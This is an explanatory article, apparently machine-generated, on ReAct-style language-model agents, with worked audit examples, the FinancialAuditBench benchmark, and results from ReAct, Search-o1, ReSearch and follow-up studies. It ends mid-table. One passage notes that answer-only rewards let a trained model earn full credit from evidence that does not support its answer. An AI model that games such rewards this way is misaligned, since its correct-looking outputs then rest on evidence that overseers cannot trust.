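# ReAct-style agents and their limits in specialised analytical work such as auditing

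## Language-model agents, audits and domain strategy

A language-model agent is a computer program that works through a task one action at a time. A language model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Many such agents follow ReAct, a 2022 method that alternates reasoning with tool use. Because the method is general, the same program can repair software, search the web or go through a company's invoices. Auditors, medical coders and engineers who investigate outages, by contrast, have habits particular to their trade about which record to open first and which records to distrust. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents do worse without those habits, and by how much. Financial auditing is a good field for such experiments because the profession has written down many of its habits.

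### How an agent runs

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Given a prompt from a person or another program, it writes a continuation, such as an answer, a plan or a piece of code. Models often do better on hard problems when they write out the intermediate steps first, a method called chain-of-thought. With this method by itself, the model can use only what it learned in training and what is in the prompt, so it cannot open a file to check its reasoning.

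In a tool call, the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a command to list a folder's contents. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The harness also limits the run's time and number of steps, and it keeps the trajectory, the full record of the run. All the text the model works from has to fit in its context window, the amount it can read at once, so every file an agent opens uses up room.

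Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, used a very simple harness. Their agents had a single tool, which ran typed commands in an isolated workspace with no network connection. A run ended when the agent sent a completion signal or reached 200 calls to the model. The standing instructions told the agent to act as "a senior auditor" and apply professional judgment. Most of the other instructions covered practical details, such as leaving the column headers unchanged, saving the file before finishing and using the listed software libraries. One task prompt, three short sentences long, specified the spreadsheet to complete, the folders to use and where to save the result, and referred the agent to the procedures in the workbook.

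*FinancialAuditBench* is a benchmark for comparing agents on 90 tasks built around six invented companies, with an average of 179 files per company. Each task has a rubric of about ten checks, and the strict pass rate counts only attempts that meet every check. A harsher measure, pass^k, is the share of tasks on which all k independent attempts succeed. With eight attempts per task, an agent that has a 90% chance of passing on each attempt would pass every attempt on only about 43% of tasks (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43).

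### One sale, as an auditor sees it

A financial statement audit checks whether a company's reported figures are supported by enough evidence and accurate within a set tolerance. Much of the work is picking items from the books and testing them. In the university lecture slides *Ch7. Revenue and Collection Cycle*, Yu follows one such item, a $10,000 sale from XYZ Wholesale to ABC Retailers, from order to bank. The sale consists of 50 office chairs at $100 each and 20 standing desks at $250 each.

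| Document | Who makes it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order, 1 October | The customer | ABC asked for these goods at these prices |
| Bill of lading, 4 October | The seller and the carrier, whose driver or agent signs | The goods left the seller's hands |
| Invoice INV-9901, 5 October | The seller | The seller billed $10,000, with 2% off for payment within ten days |
| Sales journal, 5 October | The seller | The seller recorded $10,000 of revenue |
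| Deposit slip, 8 October | The seller's cashier, on the bank's form | $9,800 from ABC went into a deposit of $13,000 |

The auditor starts from the line in the sales journal and works back, checking whether the customer ordered these goods, whether and when the same quantities shipped, and whether the invoice is calculated correctly. The auditor then checks the payment. ABC paid $9,800 on a $10,000 invoice because it took the 2% discount, and the bank received $13,000 because the cashier banked another customer's cheque for $3,200 on the same day. Someone who only compared the figures would wrongly flag both differences, even though the sale is valid.

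Vouching means going from the books back to the documents. Usage is loose. Becker's *Vouching Definition* notes that the word sometimes means any comparison of two items, and the exam-preparation company UWorld warns that the CPA exam, the licensing test for American accountants, sometimes uses "trace" to mean "vouch". The direction is what matters. In another of Yu's examples, the journal lists invoice INV-9902 for $4,500, but no bill of lading exists for it. Vouching exposes that sale as possibly fictitious. Yu also describes a shipment of 40 units that the company never billed. An auditor who only vouches will miss it, because no journal entry leads to it. To find it, the auditor has to start from the shipping records and work forward to the journal.

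In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of listed companies. Its standard *AS 2810* defines a misstatement as a difference between what a company reports and what it should have reported under the accounting rules, whether through error or fraud. The difference can be in an item's amount, classification, presentation or disclosure. If INV-9902 is fabricated, revenue is misstated by $4,500. If a company books a real sale in December but the goods leave the warehouse in January, that is also a misstatement.

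The PCAOB's *AS 1105* defines evidence as all the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion, including information that contradicts the company's managers. It treats quantity and quality separately, and an auditor cannot make up for poor-quality evidence by collecting more of it.

A bank's document is stronger evidence than the client's own because the bank keeps its own records and ordinarily has no interest in making the client's revenue look larger. Suppose the auditor checks a sale against a cash receipts report that the client prepared. The report may come from the same people and software as the sales journal, so an honest mistake can flow into both records, and whoever invented a sale may well be able to invent a matching receipt. Agreement between the two is therefore weak support for the sale.

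The reliability of audit evidence depends on how it reaches the auditor as well as on who produced it. A client could edit a bank statement before passing it on. When a company supplies electronic documents that it received from outside, the PCAOB therefore expects the auditor to test whether the company has changed them, or to test the controls that would prevent it. For confirmations, in which the auditor asks a bank or a customer to verify a balance, the auditor sends the request and receives the reply directly under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*. Yu treats the deposit slip as independent confirmation, but the client's cashier fills it in, so by this logic a statement straight from the bank would be better.

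Even the best bank record shows only that money arrived. Companies receive money for many reasons besides sales, as UWorld points out, so the auditor still needs the bill of lading to show that the company shipped goods.

The auditor records in a workpaper which items they tested, which documents they tested them against, and what they found. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires the file to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no earlier connection to the job to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions. In *FinancialAuditBench*, the agent has to hand in the workpaper as a spreadsheet with a fixed template.

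### What domain strategy is

Domain strategy is practitioners' working knowledge of where to look, in what order, what counts as evidence, and when to stop.

Auditors decide where to look by assessing risk. American auditors must presume a risk of fraud in how a company records revenue before they examine any invoices. Managers usually gain from overstating sales, so Yu rates the risk of invented sales above the risk of omitted ones. An estimate like this, made before reading the documents, is called a risk prior. Based on it, the auditor checks INV-9902 before the stationery budget.

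Order includes the direction of testing. The auditor works from the journal to the documents to find invented sales, and from the documents to the journal to find missing ones. Order also covers what to try next. If ABC never answers a request to confirm what it owes, the auditor follows up and then turns to other records, such as later cash receipts, shipping documents and purchase orders. Yu ranks the later cash receipts as the most persuasive of these.

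Judging evidence requires an auditor to know that information from the bank is preferable to the client's report, and why. An auditor who understands the reasons can also rank a document that no rule mentions.

Deciding when to stop is the least obvious part. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the auditor must decide whether the evidence is sufficient and gather more if substantial doubt remains about something that matters. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence on the financial statements as a whole qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, so "could not verify" is a legitimate result. A cap of 200 calls also ends a run, but it does so whether or not the evidence is sufficient.

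A language model can answer questions about auditing correctly and still fail to apply the same facts in an audit. It can explain what a bill of lading is, calculate 2% of $10,000, and, in an exam, pick a bank statement over a client's report as better evidence. Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models did well on CPA exam questions. Yet auditors who read the workpapers agents completed for the benchmark found cases in which an agent had vouched receivables, the money customers owe, to a cash receipts report prepared by the client instead of a bank statement. The figures matched, but the agent needed to detect, without being prompted, that one came from the wrong source.

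The line between domain knowledge and strategy is not sharp. The rule that external evidence is more reliable than internal evidence appears in a public standard, so a model may well have encountered it in training. Strategy means applying the rule at the right point in the work without a reminder. An agent that fails to apply it once does not necessarily lack strategy, since it might never have opened the folder with the bank's documents. The same auditors also saw agents fail at plain searching. An agent would read a summary schedule of shipments near the year-end, find too little detail and conclude that the information did not exist, although the full shipping log contained it.

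### Three claims in one

The statement that general-purpose agents lack domain strategy runs together three claims that need different support:

- (a) The loop itself contains no domain strategy.
- (b) The model's training does not reliably supply it.
- (c) Adding it improves results with the same model and the same tools.

Claim (a) is true by construction. The harness calls the model, runs the tool, adds the output and repeats, and nothing in that code ranks evidence from a bank above evidence from a client. But very little follows from this, because the strategy could come from the model's training or from the files. In *FinancialAuditBench*, much of it comes from the files, which give the agent the assessed risks, the audit plan and a workpaper template listing the procedures to perform. Human auditors have already decided most of where to look, so a poor score on that benchmark is hardly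 evidence that agents cannot decide this themselves.

Claim (b) is empirical, and it can hold for one model but fail for its successor. It also depends on how strictly "reliably" is defined. An agent that goes to the bank statement on six attempts out of eight has the strategy in some sense, but not consistently enough for an audit firm to depend on. A good test would withhold the guidance and examine the agent's trajectories to see which documents it opened and what it accepted as proof, because an agent can reach the right answer from the wrong document.

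Claim (c) is empirical too, and it is a claim about a difference. Write S(m, t, b, d) for the score of an agent with model m, tools t, step budget b and domain strategy d. Then (c) amounts to

S(m, t, b, d) > S(m, t, b, none).

It can differ from (b). A model that lacks the strategy may fail to follow it even when it is written down, and a reminder may still help a model that mostly has it.

The inequality also shows that a gain may have nothing to do with strategy if anything changes besides the switch from "none" to d, or if S is poorly chosen. The same problems can affect a test of (b), where a failure may come from the set-up rather than from what the model learned in training.

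- A weak baseline. Huang and colleagues put a note in their standing instructions to explain what "Account ID" meant, because some models kept confusing it. A researcher who gave that note to the specialised agent and not to the general one would measure an improvement, and might credit it to audit expertise.
- A different model, or the same model on a different setting. On this benchmark the strict pass rate of one model rose from 23.61% to 71.11% when the researchers turned up its reasoning effort, with no change in what anyone had told it about auditing.
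- Different tools. A ready-made function that matches invoices to bills of lading does part of the auditor's thinking. One could fairly call that strategy in the form of software, but a comparison with an agent that has only a command line cannot separate the strategy from the convenience.
- A larger step budget. An instruction to check four documents for every sale also makes the agent read more. The general agent needs the same number of calls, and ideally an instruction to keep looking, before anyone can say that the choice of documents made the difference.
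- A one-sided metric. Recall is the share of the true items that a system finds. Suppose a journal of 1,000 sales contains ten invented ones. An agent that flags all 1,000 has perfect recall and leaves the auditor with 990 false alarms. An instruction to be suspicious of revenue could raise recall in just this way, so a gain in recall means little without a count of false alarms beside it.

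## ReAct, the 2022 method of alternating reasoning and tool use

Before ReAct, researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting in language models separately. Chain-of-thought used no tools. In other projects, models chose actions in simulated homes or web browsers, but they usually wrote nothing about their goals or progress. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for reasoning and acting, combined the two in one stream of text.

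### The method in symbols

At time step t, an agent receives an observation o_t, such as a search result, and takes an action a_t from a set A of allowed actions. The observations and actions so far make up its context:

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

A policy, π(a_t | c_t), gives the probability of each possible action a_t in the context c_t. In a language-model agent, the model is the policy, since it reads c_t as text and writes the next action.

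Yao and colleagues enlarged the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, meaning any text the model could write. They call an action from L a thought. A thought has no effect on the outside world, so no observation comes back. If the agent writes the thought â_t, the only result is a longer context:

c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t)

Each thought becomes part of the context the model uses to choose its next action. For example, an agent in a simulated kitchen is more likely to walk to the sink if it has just written that it is holding the knife and needs the sink next.

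L, the set of possible thoughts, has no limit, so an agent would struggle to learn from scratch which thoughts are useful. Yao and colleagues therefore started with a model that could already write fluently, Google's PaLM-540B, and used it without further training in their main experiments. Their prompts included one to six worked examples, in which a person had solved a similar task and written down their thoughts alongside their actions. The examples for question answering had a thought before every action. Those for longer tasks had only a few thoughts, and the timing was left to the model.

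The loop takes a few lines of pseudocode:

```
context = worked examples + question
repeat until the step limit:
    thought, action = model(context)
    if action is finish[answer]:
        return answer
    observation = run(action)
    context = context + thought + action + observation
return no answer
```

A run ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches the limit. The pseudocode doesn't test whether the evidence is sufficient, so the harness accepts an answer whether the model has searched once or six times. An IBM explainer on ReAct agents describes another stopping rule, which ends the loop once the model's confidence in a possible answer passes a threshold.

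### The Apple Remote question

HotpotQA is a set of questions that each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. Yao and colleagues illustrate their method with one of them, which asks what device besides the Apple Remote can control the program that the remote was originally meant for.

The agent could take three actions. Search[entity] returned the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that title, or a list of five similar titles if no such page existed. Lookup[string] returned the next sentence on the page that contained the string, like the find function in a browser. Finish[answer] ended the run.

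| Step | What the thought does | Action | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Splits the question in two: find the program, then find what else controls it | search[Apple Remote] | Apple designed the remote for a media program called Front Row |
| 2 | Picks out the program's name and makes it the next target | search[Front Row] | No page has that exact title; a list of similar titles |
| 3 | Responds to the failed search by choosing a title from the list | search[Front Row (software)] | An Apple Remote or the keyboard function keys control the program |
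| 4 | Picks out the answer | finish[keyboard function keys] | The run ends |

The agent did not need lookup here, but one of the worked examples in the prompt uses it. The question in that example is about the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. The page's opening does not name the area, so the example uses lookup[eastern sector], which returns a sentence naming the High Plains, and then searches for the High Plains.

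Yao and colleagues also ran an agent with the same tools but without written thoughts. It took three actions on the Apple Remote question and then failed to work out the answer from what it had read. *ALR²* (2024) describes a different failure, in a model that first extracted relevant facts from a long text and then reasoned from them. The model invented a fact, that Apple's newer Siri Remote also works with Front Row, and answered "Siri Remote".

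### Results with PaLM-540B

Yao and colleagues tested question answering on HotpotQA and fact-checking on FEVER, a set of claims that a system must label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. An answer on HotpotQA counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly.

| Prompting method | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
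| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain-of-thought, majority vote of 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Sampled chain-of-thought, with ReAct as fallback | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, with sampled chain-of-thought as fallback | 35.1 | 62.0 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than both chain-of-thought and answering directly, partly because of its search tool. The tool usually needed a page's exact title and returned only a few sentences. Yao and colleagues had made it weak on purpose so that the model would have to reason its way to the right page. ReAct beat chain-of-thought by 4.6 points on FEVER, where a true claim and a false one may differ only in a detail such as a date. One claim dates the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010. The ReAct agent looked up the film, found that it came out in 2007 and refuted the claim, while chain-of-thought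 accepted the 2010 date.

Systems built for the two tasks scored far higher than any of these, at 67.5% and 89.5%. Those systems were trained on roughly 140,000 and 90,000 examples, according to *ReAct*, a post by Yao and Cao (2022) on Google's research blog. The prompted model was given six examples for one task and three for the other.

The best results came from combining the model's memory with search, using two fallback rules. Under the first rule, the system runs ReAct and switches to sampled chain-of-thought if ReAct has not answered within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. More steps did not help, and only 0.84% of correct HotpotQA runs took seven steps. Under the second rule, the model writes n separate chains of thought and takes the most common answer. If fewer than n/2 of the chains agree on that answer (ten or fewer when n is 21), the system runs ReAct, because low agreement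 suggests the model's memory is unreliable.

Both rules can miss wrong answers. The first catches only runs that produce no answer. The second catches only disagreement, so it misses a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

The larger gains came in tasks that require many actions. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, where a typical task is to put a clean knife on a countertop and a home can have more than 50 places to look. Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on 134 games, using six sets of worked examples. With its best set, ReAct completed 71% of the games, compared with 45% for the best set without thoughts. The best of six results overstates how well either method typically performs, and ReAct's average was 57%. But even with its worst set, ReAct completed 48%, more than the best result without thoughts. An earlier agent that had learned from 100,000 expert runs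 for each type of task completed 37%.

Two runs of the knife task help explain the difference. The agent without thoughts found the knife in the second place it looked. It then tried to clean the knife without walking to the sink, got the reply "Nothing happens", and kept repeating the same few commands. The ReAct agent made eleven stops before it found the knife, passing six closed cabinets and drawers without opening them. After picking up the knife, though, it wrote that it had to go to the sink next, and completed the task. In this run the thoughts helped the agent keep track of the job but did little for its search, which would have missed a knife in any of the closed drawers.

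WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. The ReAct agent bought a fully suitable product for 40% of 500 instructions, compared with 30.1% for an agent that acted without writing thoughts. One instruction asked for a sixteen-pack of apple-cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. The agent without thoughts clicked on the first result, a strawberry-banana snack costing $85, and bought it. The ReAct agent wrote down why each result fell short, opened a more promising one and found the right flavour and pack size among its options. Human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time, and they looked at more products and reworded their searches more often than the agents did.

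Yao and colleagues also tested a restricted kind of thought on ALFWorld. The agent could restate its goal and the part of the task it was working on, but its examples contained no thoughts about when a part was complete, what to do next or where household objects tend to be. The average score fell from 57% to 48%, and the best from 71% to 53%. The three missing kinds of thought are close to domain strategy for household tasks, so this is an early test of something like claim (c), with the same model and tools. The test is rough because the restricted thoughts also appeared more often in the examples, and because all three kinds were removed together, so we cannot tell which of them mattered. Later researchers have disputed how much of ReAct's gain comes from the thoughts.

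There is some evidence that the thoughts steer the actions. After one ALFWorld run failed, a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then completed the task. This is only one example, and the hints may have contained much of the solution.

### Training smaller models on ReAct runs

The smaller PaLM models, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, were bad at learning the method from a few examples. On HotpotQA, ReAct was the worst of the four basic prompting methods for both. Yao and colleagues then collected 3,000 ReAct runs in which the 540-billion-parameter model had reached the right answer, and trained the smaller models to reproduce the thoughts, actions and observations in those runs.

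This reversed the ranking, making ReAct the best of the four methods. The 8-billion model trained this way beat every way of prompting the 62-billion model, and the trained 62-billion model beat every way of prompting the 540-billion one. Training on direct answers or on chains of thought worked much less well. Yao and colleagues argue that this is because such training teaches a model to memorise facts, some possibly false, while training on ReAct runs teaches it how to look facts up, which carries over to new questions.

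The selection kept every run with a correct final answer, whatever the evidence for it, and this weakness matters for audit work. In a hand-checked sample of correct ReAct answers, 6% rested on invented reasoning or facts, and runs like these would have qualified as training material. For example, one question asked whether the board game *San Marco* or *About Time* came out first. The search for *About Time* found nothing, so the model assumed it was a 2013 film and answered "San Marco", which was correct.

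### How the runs failed

Yao and colleagues checked 200 HotpotQA runs by hand, 100 from ReAct and 100 from chain-of-thought. Half of each method's runs had wrong answers, and they assigned a cause to each one.

| Cause of the wrong answer | ReAct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, including getting stuck in repetition | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | does not apply |
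| Invented reasoning or facts (hallucination) | 0% | 56% |
| Answer was right but did not match the reference precisely | 29% | 28% |

More than a quarter of the "wrong" answers from each method were arguably correct. For example, when asked for the nationality of the man who developed the dictator game, an economics experiment, the ReAct agent answered "Israeli" and was marked wrong because the reference answer was "Israel-American". Excluding such cases, about two thirds of ReAct's failures came from faulty reasoning and the other third from useless searches.

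In one common pattern, particular to ReAct, the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Yao and colleagues suspected that the cause was their method of generating text, which always chose the most probable next word. Each repetition also stays in the context, which plausibly makes another more likely. Newer systems can still get stuck this way. *TIMA* (2026), a paper on memory in agents, includes a sample output on the Apple Remote question. The model searches once, correctly names Front Row, and then repeats garbled versions of one sentence about it.

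The hallucination figures of 0% and 56% show the benefit of grounding, which means tying the reasoning to text the agent has retrieved. Grounding also reduces flexibility. In a chain of thought, the model can lay out the whole argument and fill any gap with something plausible, so the argument keeps its structure but some of its facts may be false. A ReAct agent has to get the missing fact from its tool. If the tool returns nothing useful, the agent has to recognise this, write a new query and resume the argument with the useless result still in its context. The fallback rules work because each method can help where the other tends to fail.

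Grounding is less reassuring for an auditor than the 0% hallucination figure might suggest. It means only that a fact came from something the agent retrieved, which could be a cash receipts report prepared by the client. The agents in *FinancialAuditBench* that vouched receivables to such a report made a mistake without hallucinating anything. HotpotQA could hardly have exposed this mistake, because all of its evidence comes from Wikipedia and the agent never has to choose between a bank's record and a client's.

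### What a growing context costs

The model keeps no memory between calls apart from the text that the harness sends it, so in the basic loop each call includes everything that came before. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose the prompt has p tokens and each step adds s tokens of thought, action and observation. Call number k then reads p + (k−1)s tokens, and a run of n calls reads

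np + s·n(n−1)/2 tokens.

With a 3,000-token prompt, 1,500 new tokens per step and 40 calls, the model processes 1.29 million input tokens in total, 120,000 from repeating the prompt and 1,170,000 from repeating earlier steps. The last call's context is only 61,500 tokens, but most of that material has been processed many times. Doubling the run to 80 calls almost quadruples the total, to 4.98 million. At the 200 calls that *FinancialAuditBench* allows, the total would be about 30 million tokens and the final context about 300,000.

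This was hardly an issue at seven steps. In 2022 the worked examples were the tighter constraint, and Yao and colleagues warned that tasks with many possible actions would need more examples than a prompt could hold. Long runs need other remedies, and two are common. Codex Agent Loop Notes' *ReAct*, an unsigned set of study notes on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes both as solutions to problems that arise when engineers use the ReAct loop in practice.

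With prompt caching, the company running the model stores the model's internal calculations for text it has already processed. Each call in a ReAct loop begins with the exact text of the previous call, so only the added text needs processing. In the 40-call example, the model processes 61,500 new tokens and reuses stored calculations for the other 1.23 million. If a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, the bill falls to about a seventh. Caching does not free any room in the context window, and the model still has to pick out the relevant information from all the earlier text. The saving also depends on keeping that text unchanged, because the model has to reprocess everything that follows a change.

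Context compression replaces older steps with a summary. Suppose the harness in the example does this after every ten calls, and each summary is 2,000 tokens long. The 40 calls then read 450,000 tokens, and writing the three summaries takes another 58,000. The total of 508,000 is about 40% of the original, and it now grows in proportion to the number of calls instead of roughly with its square. But a summary leaves out details. In an audit, it might keep the fact that 40 sales agreed with the evidence but omit which document supported each one, which the workpaper has to record.

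### The loop in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, the harness had to find the action in the model's text. For example, the older prompt format of DSPy, a software library for building programs around language models, numbered each thought, action and observation, and required each action to be either Search[query] or Finish[answer]. A harness has trouble reading such text if the model forgets a bracket or adds a comment.

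In a structured tool call, the action arrives separately from the reasoning, as a named tool with its inputs in fixed fields. In Codex Agent Loop Notes, a thought corresponds to an item of type "reasoning", an action to a function call, and an observation to the function's output, with an identifier that links it to the call. Harnesses no longer strictly need the original prompt format, as IBM points out, although most ReAct agents still use it or borrow from it.

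Developers also began to train the models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Models trained this way, called reasoning models, write long chains of thought without worked examples, but they still had gaps in their knowledge. In *Search-o1*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) counted signs of doubt in the output of one such model, QwQ-32B-Preview, on graduate-level science questions. The word "perhaps" appeared more than 30 times per answer on average.

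Search-o1 lets a reasoning model search in the middle of its reasoning, through instructions alone and with no further training:

1. The model reasons until it needs a fact, then writes a query between two special markers.
2. The harness detects the closing marker, pauses the model and retrieves up to ten documents from the web.
3. In a separate call, the same model reads the documents together with the query and the reasoning so far, and writes a short extract of what is relevant.
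4. The harness inserts the extract into the original reasoning, and the model continues from there.

The third step distinguishes Search-o1 from a plain ReAct loop. It keeps whole web pages out of the main context, which makes s smaller in the cost formula. Li and colleagues compared Search-o1 with simpler arrangements of the same model on science questions (GPQA), HotpotQA and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

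| Arrangement of QwQ-32B-Preview | GPQA (%) | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 58.1 | 25.4 | 33.0 |
| One search before reasoning | 58.6 | 34.2 | 24.1 |
| Search whenever the model chooses | 61.6 | 43.0 | 26.8 |
| Search-o1 | 63.6 | 45.2 | 33.0 |

On HotpotQA, a single search added about nine points, letting the model decide when to search added about nine more, and the extracts added about two. The extracts also added two points on GPQA, only four of its 198 questions. On the programming problems, searching made the model worse, and the extracts only returned it to its performance without search.

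The value of free searching also depended on the model. Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 47.0% on GPQA with free searching and 47.5% with a single search, but free searching raised its HotpotQA score by six points. Results for the ReAct loop with one model and one kind of task may therefore not hold for others. Search-o1 later served as a baseline in research on detecting financial fraud.

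*A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) separates systems like this, which get their search behaviour from a prompt, from systems that get it from further training. In *ReSearch* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters to search. *Search-R1* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to teach models to reason with search engines.

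ReSearch gives the model no worked solutions to imitate. The prompt describes the search tool and the tags that mark reasoning, queries, results and the final answer. For each training question the model makes five attempts, searching Wikipedia as often as it likes. An attempt's reward is the word overlap between its answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attempt with no overlap earns 0.1 if it used the tags properly and 0 otherwise. The training method, called GRPO, then compares each reward r_i with the others for the same question:

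A_i = (r_i − mean of the five rewards) / (their standard deviation)

Suppose one attempt is right, two are wrong but properly formatted, and two are wrong and badly formatted. Their rewards are 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.24. The right attempt gets a value of about +2.0, the properly formatted wrong ones about −0.4, and the badly formatted ones about −0.6. Training raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the right attempt, including its choices of when to search and for what, and lowers it for the rest. Two other terms in the method limit how much the model can change at once.

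The training calculation leaves out the retrieved text because the model did not write it. In ReAct's 2022 terms, training adjusts how the model produces thoughts and actions, and treats the observations as given.

Chen and colleagues trained their models on about 20,000 questions from one dataset, MuSiQue, and tested them on four. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.5% exact match on HotpotQA, against 34.4% for the best prompted method and 30.3% for one that alternated retrieval with chain-of-thought, much as ReAct does. All the methods used the same retrieval software. On MuSiQue the score rose from 8.7% to 22.3%. The HotpotQA result is also 16 points above ReAct's in 2022, which used PaLM-540B, a model with more than 70 times as many parameters. The comparison with ReAct is less fair, because the newer search tool returned the five best-matching passages for any query and did not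 need a page's exact title.

During training, the models began to search more often and correct their own mistakes. One question was who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where the party of a politician named Martín Ramírez Pech operates. The model's first search returned an artist called Martín Ramírez. The model wrote that it had made a mistake and added "political party" to the query. From the new results, it identified Pech's party as Mexico's Labor Party, then looked up the Mexican election and gave the correct winner. No one had shown it how to recover from bad searches, which often caused ReAct to fail in 2022.

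But the same run shows the limits of rewarding only the final answer. The passages that Chen and colleagues print from the second search do not mention Pech. Any Mexican party would have led to the same president, so the model would have earned the full reward even if it had identified the wrong party. An auditor who reached a correct total that way would have a defective workpaper. The training could in principle teach domain strategy, but for audit work the reward would have to cover the evidence as well as the answer. ReSearch generalised well from MuSiQue to the other three datasets, but all four consist of factual questions that a search of Wikipedia can answer.

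Agents have moved towards fewer, more general tools. With the single command-line tool of *FinancialAuditBench*, an agent can list folders, search every file for a word or write a short program. A program can compare 1,000 journal entries with a shipping log in one step, while looking up each entry separately would take at least 1,000. More general tools also leave more to the model. Wikipedia's search function suggested "Front Row (software)" when the first title failed, but an agent using a command line has to think of looking in the bank's folder itself.

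All of these systems keep the core of the 2022 design. The model chooses each action from the context so far, and its thoughts change only that context. The result of each action comes back as text, and the run ends when the model signals that it is finished or the harness stops it. These systems have largely dropped the text parsing, and reasoning models can write any amount between tool calls.

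Many systems have also dropped the worked examples, which matters for specialised work. In ALFWorld, the examples showed the model how a person looks for things in a house, so every prompt included some household strategy. The standing instructions in *FinancialAuditBench* tell the agent to act as a senior auditor but give no example of how one works.

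## Experiments on where ReAct's gains come from

Yao and colleagues found that an agent completed more household tasks when it wrote thoughts, but their prompts also contained solved examples of the same kind of task. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) investigated how much the thoughts and the examples each contributed, using the same game, ALFWorld, and changing only the examples in the prompt. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) added more models, the WebShop simulation and a baseline without thoughts.

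They asked three questions:

- Does it help to spread the thoughts out between the actions?
- Does the content of the thoughts matter?
- Does it matter how closely the examples resemble the task?

ALFWorld has six types of task: putting an object somewhere; cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it somewhere; examining an object under a lamp; and putting away two objects. In the original set-up, every prompt contained two solved examples of the same type as the task.

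### Moving and emptying the thoughts

To test the placement of the thoughts, the researchers merged all the thoughts in each example into one at the start, changing "Now I find a spraybottle" to "Once I find a spraybottle", for example. In a second version, they also replaced the names with "the object" and "the desired location". To test the content, they replaced every thought with placebo advice to take a deep breath and work step by step.

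The table gives the 2025 success rates in per cent. The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games and the others 60.

| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | Guidance at the start | Same, without names | Placebo thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 41 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 50.7 | 41 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | not run | 23.3 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 26.6 | 36.6 |
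| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 46.6 | 30 |

Moving the guidance to the start helped all four OpenAI models. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained about 25 games out of 134, which is hard to attribute to chance. Claude did worse, but by only four games out of 60. Bhambri and colleagues report 95% intervals of about ten points either way for most of these results, which fits a sample of 100 games. For 60 games, an interval around a 50% score should be nearer 13 points either way.

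The placebo results give only mixed support to the researchers' conclusion that the content of the thoughts hardly matters. The GPT-4 models did better with empty thoughts than with real ones, but Claude fell from 56.6% to 30% with empty ones, well below its score with no thoughts at all. GPT-3.5-Instruct lost almost ten points. Its loss looked smaller in 2024, when Verma and colleagues reported its ReAct score as 44.7%.

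The baseline without thoughts provides stronger evidence against ReAct. The June version of GPT-4 completed 42 of 60 games when it only acted and 16 when it also wrote thoughts. GPT-3.5-Turbo also did better without thoughts, but GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude did worse without them.

A sample run suggests how thoughts can hurt performance. The agent had picked up a pencil and had to put it on a shelf. It wrote that shelf 1 was empty and so it needed another shelf, then rejected shelf 2 because there was a mug on it. After many more thoughts, it gave up on the shelves and failed. The agent completed the same task when the guidance was at the start. Actions that followed a thought were also often invalid, 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct and 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

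In another variation, the examples included two mistakes, each followed by the game's reply "Nothing happens". This raised the June GPT-4's score from 26.7% to 60%, and Bhambri and colleagues suggest that seeing mistakes helps a model avoid them. However, the full prompt they print for this variation contains no thoughts. It closely resembles the prompt for the no-thoughts baseline, on which the same model scored 70%, so the absence of thoughts may explain the gain.

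Some of the other results are of little use for judging reasoning. GPT-4o scored zero with every ALFWorld prompt because it put explanations in front of its commands, so the harness could not read them. In WebShop, no model succeeded more than 9% of the time with any prompt, compared with 40% in Yao and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4 and Claude were each tested on only 50 purchases there, so the difference between 4% and 8% is two purchases.

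### Changing the examples

The experiments on the third question found the largest effects. The researchers replaced one or both examples with examples of another task type, chosen arbitrarily. They also tried examples in which the agent walked straight to the object without searching, and examples that used synonyms for the objects and places.

| Model | ReAct | One example of another type | Both examples of another type | No searching in the examples | Synonyms |
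|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 28.3 | 1.6 | 20.1 | 1.6 |
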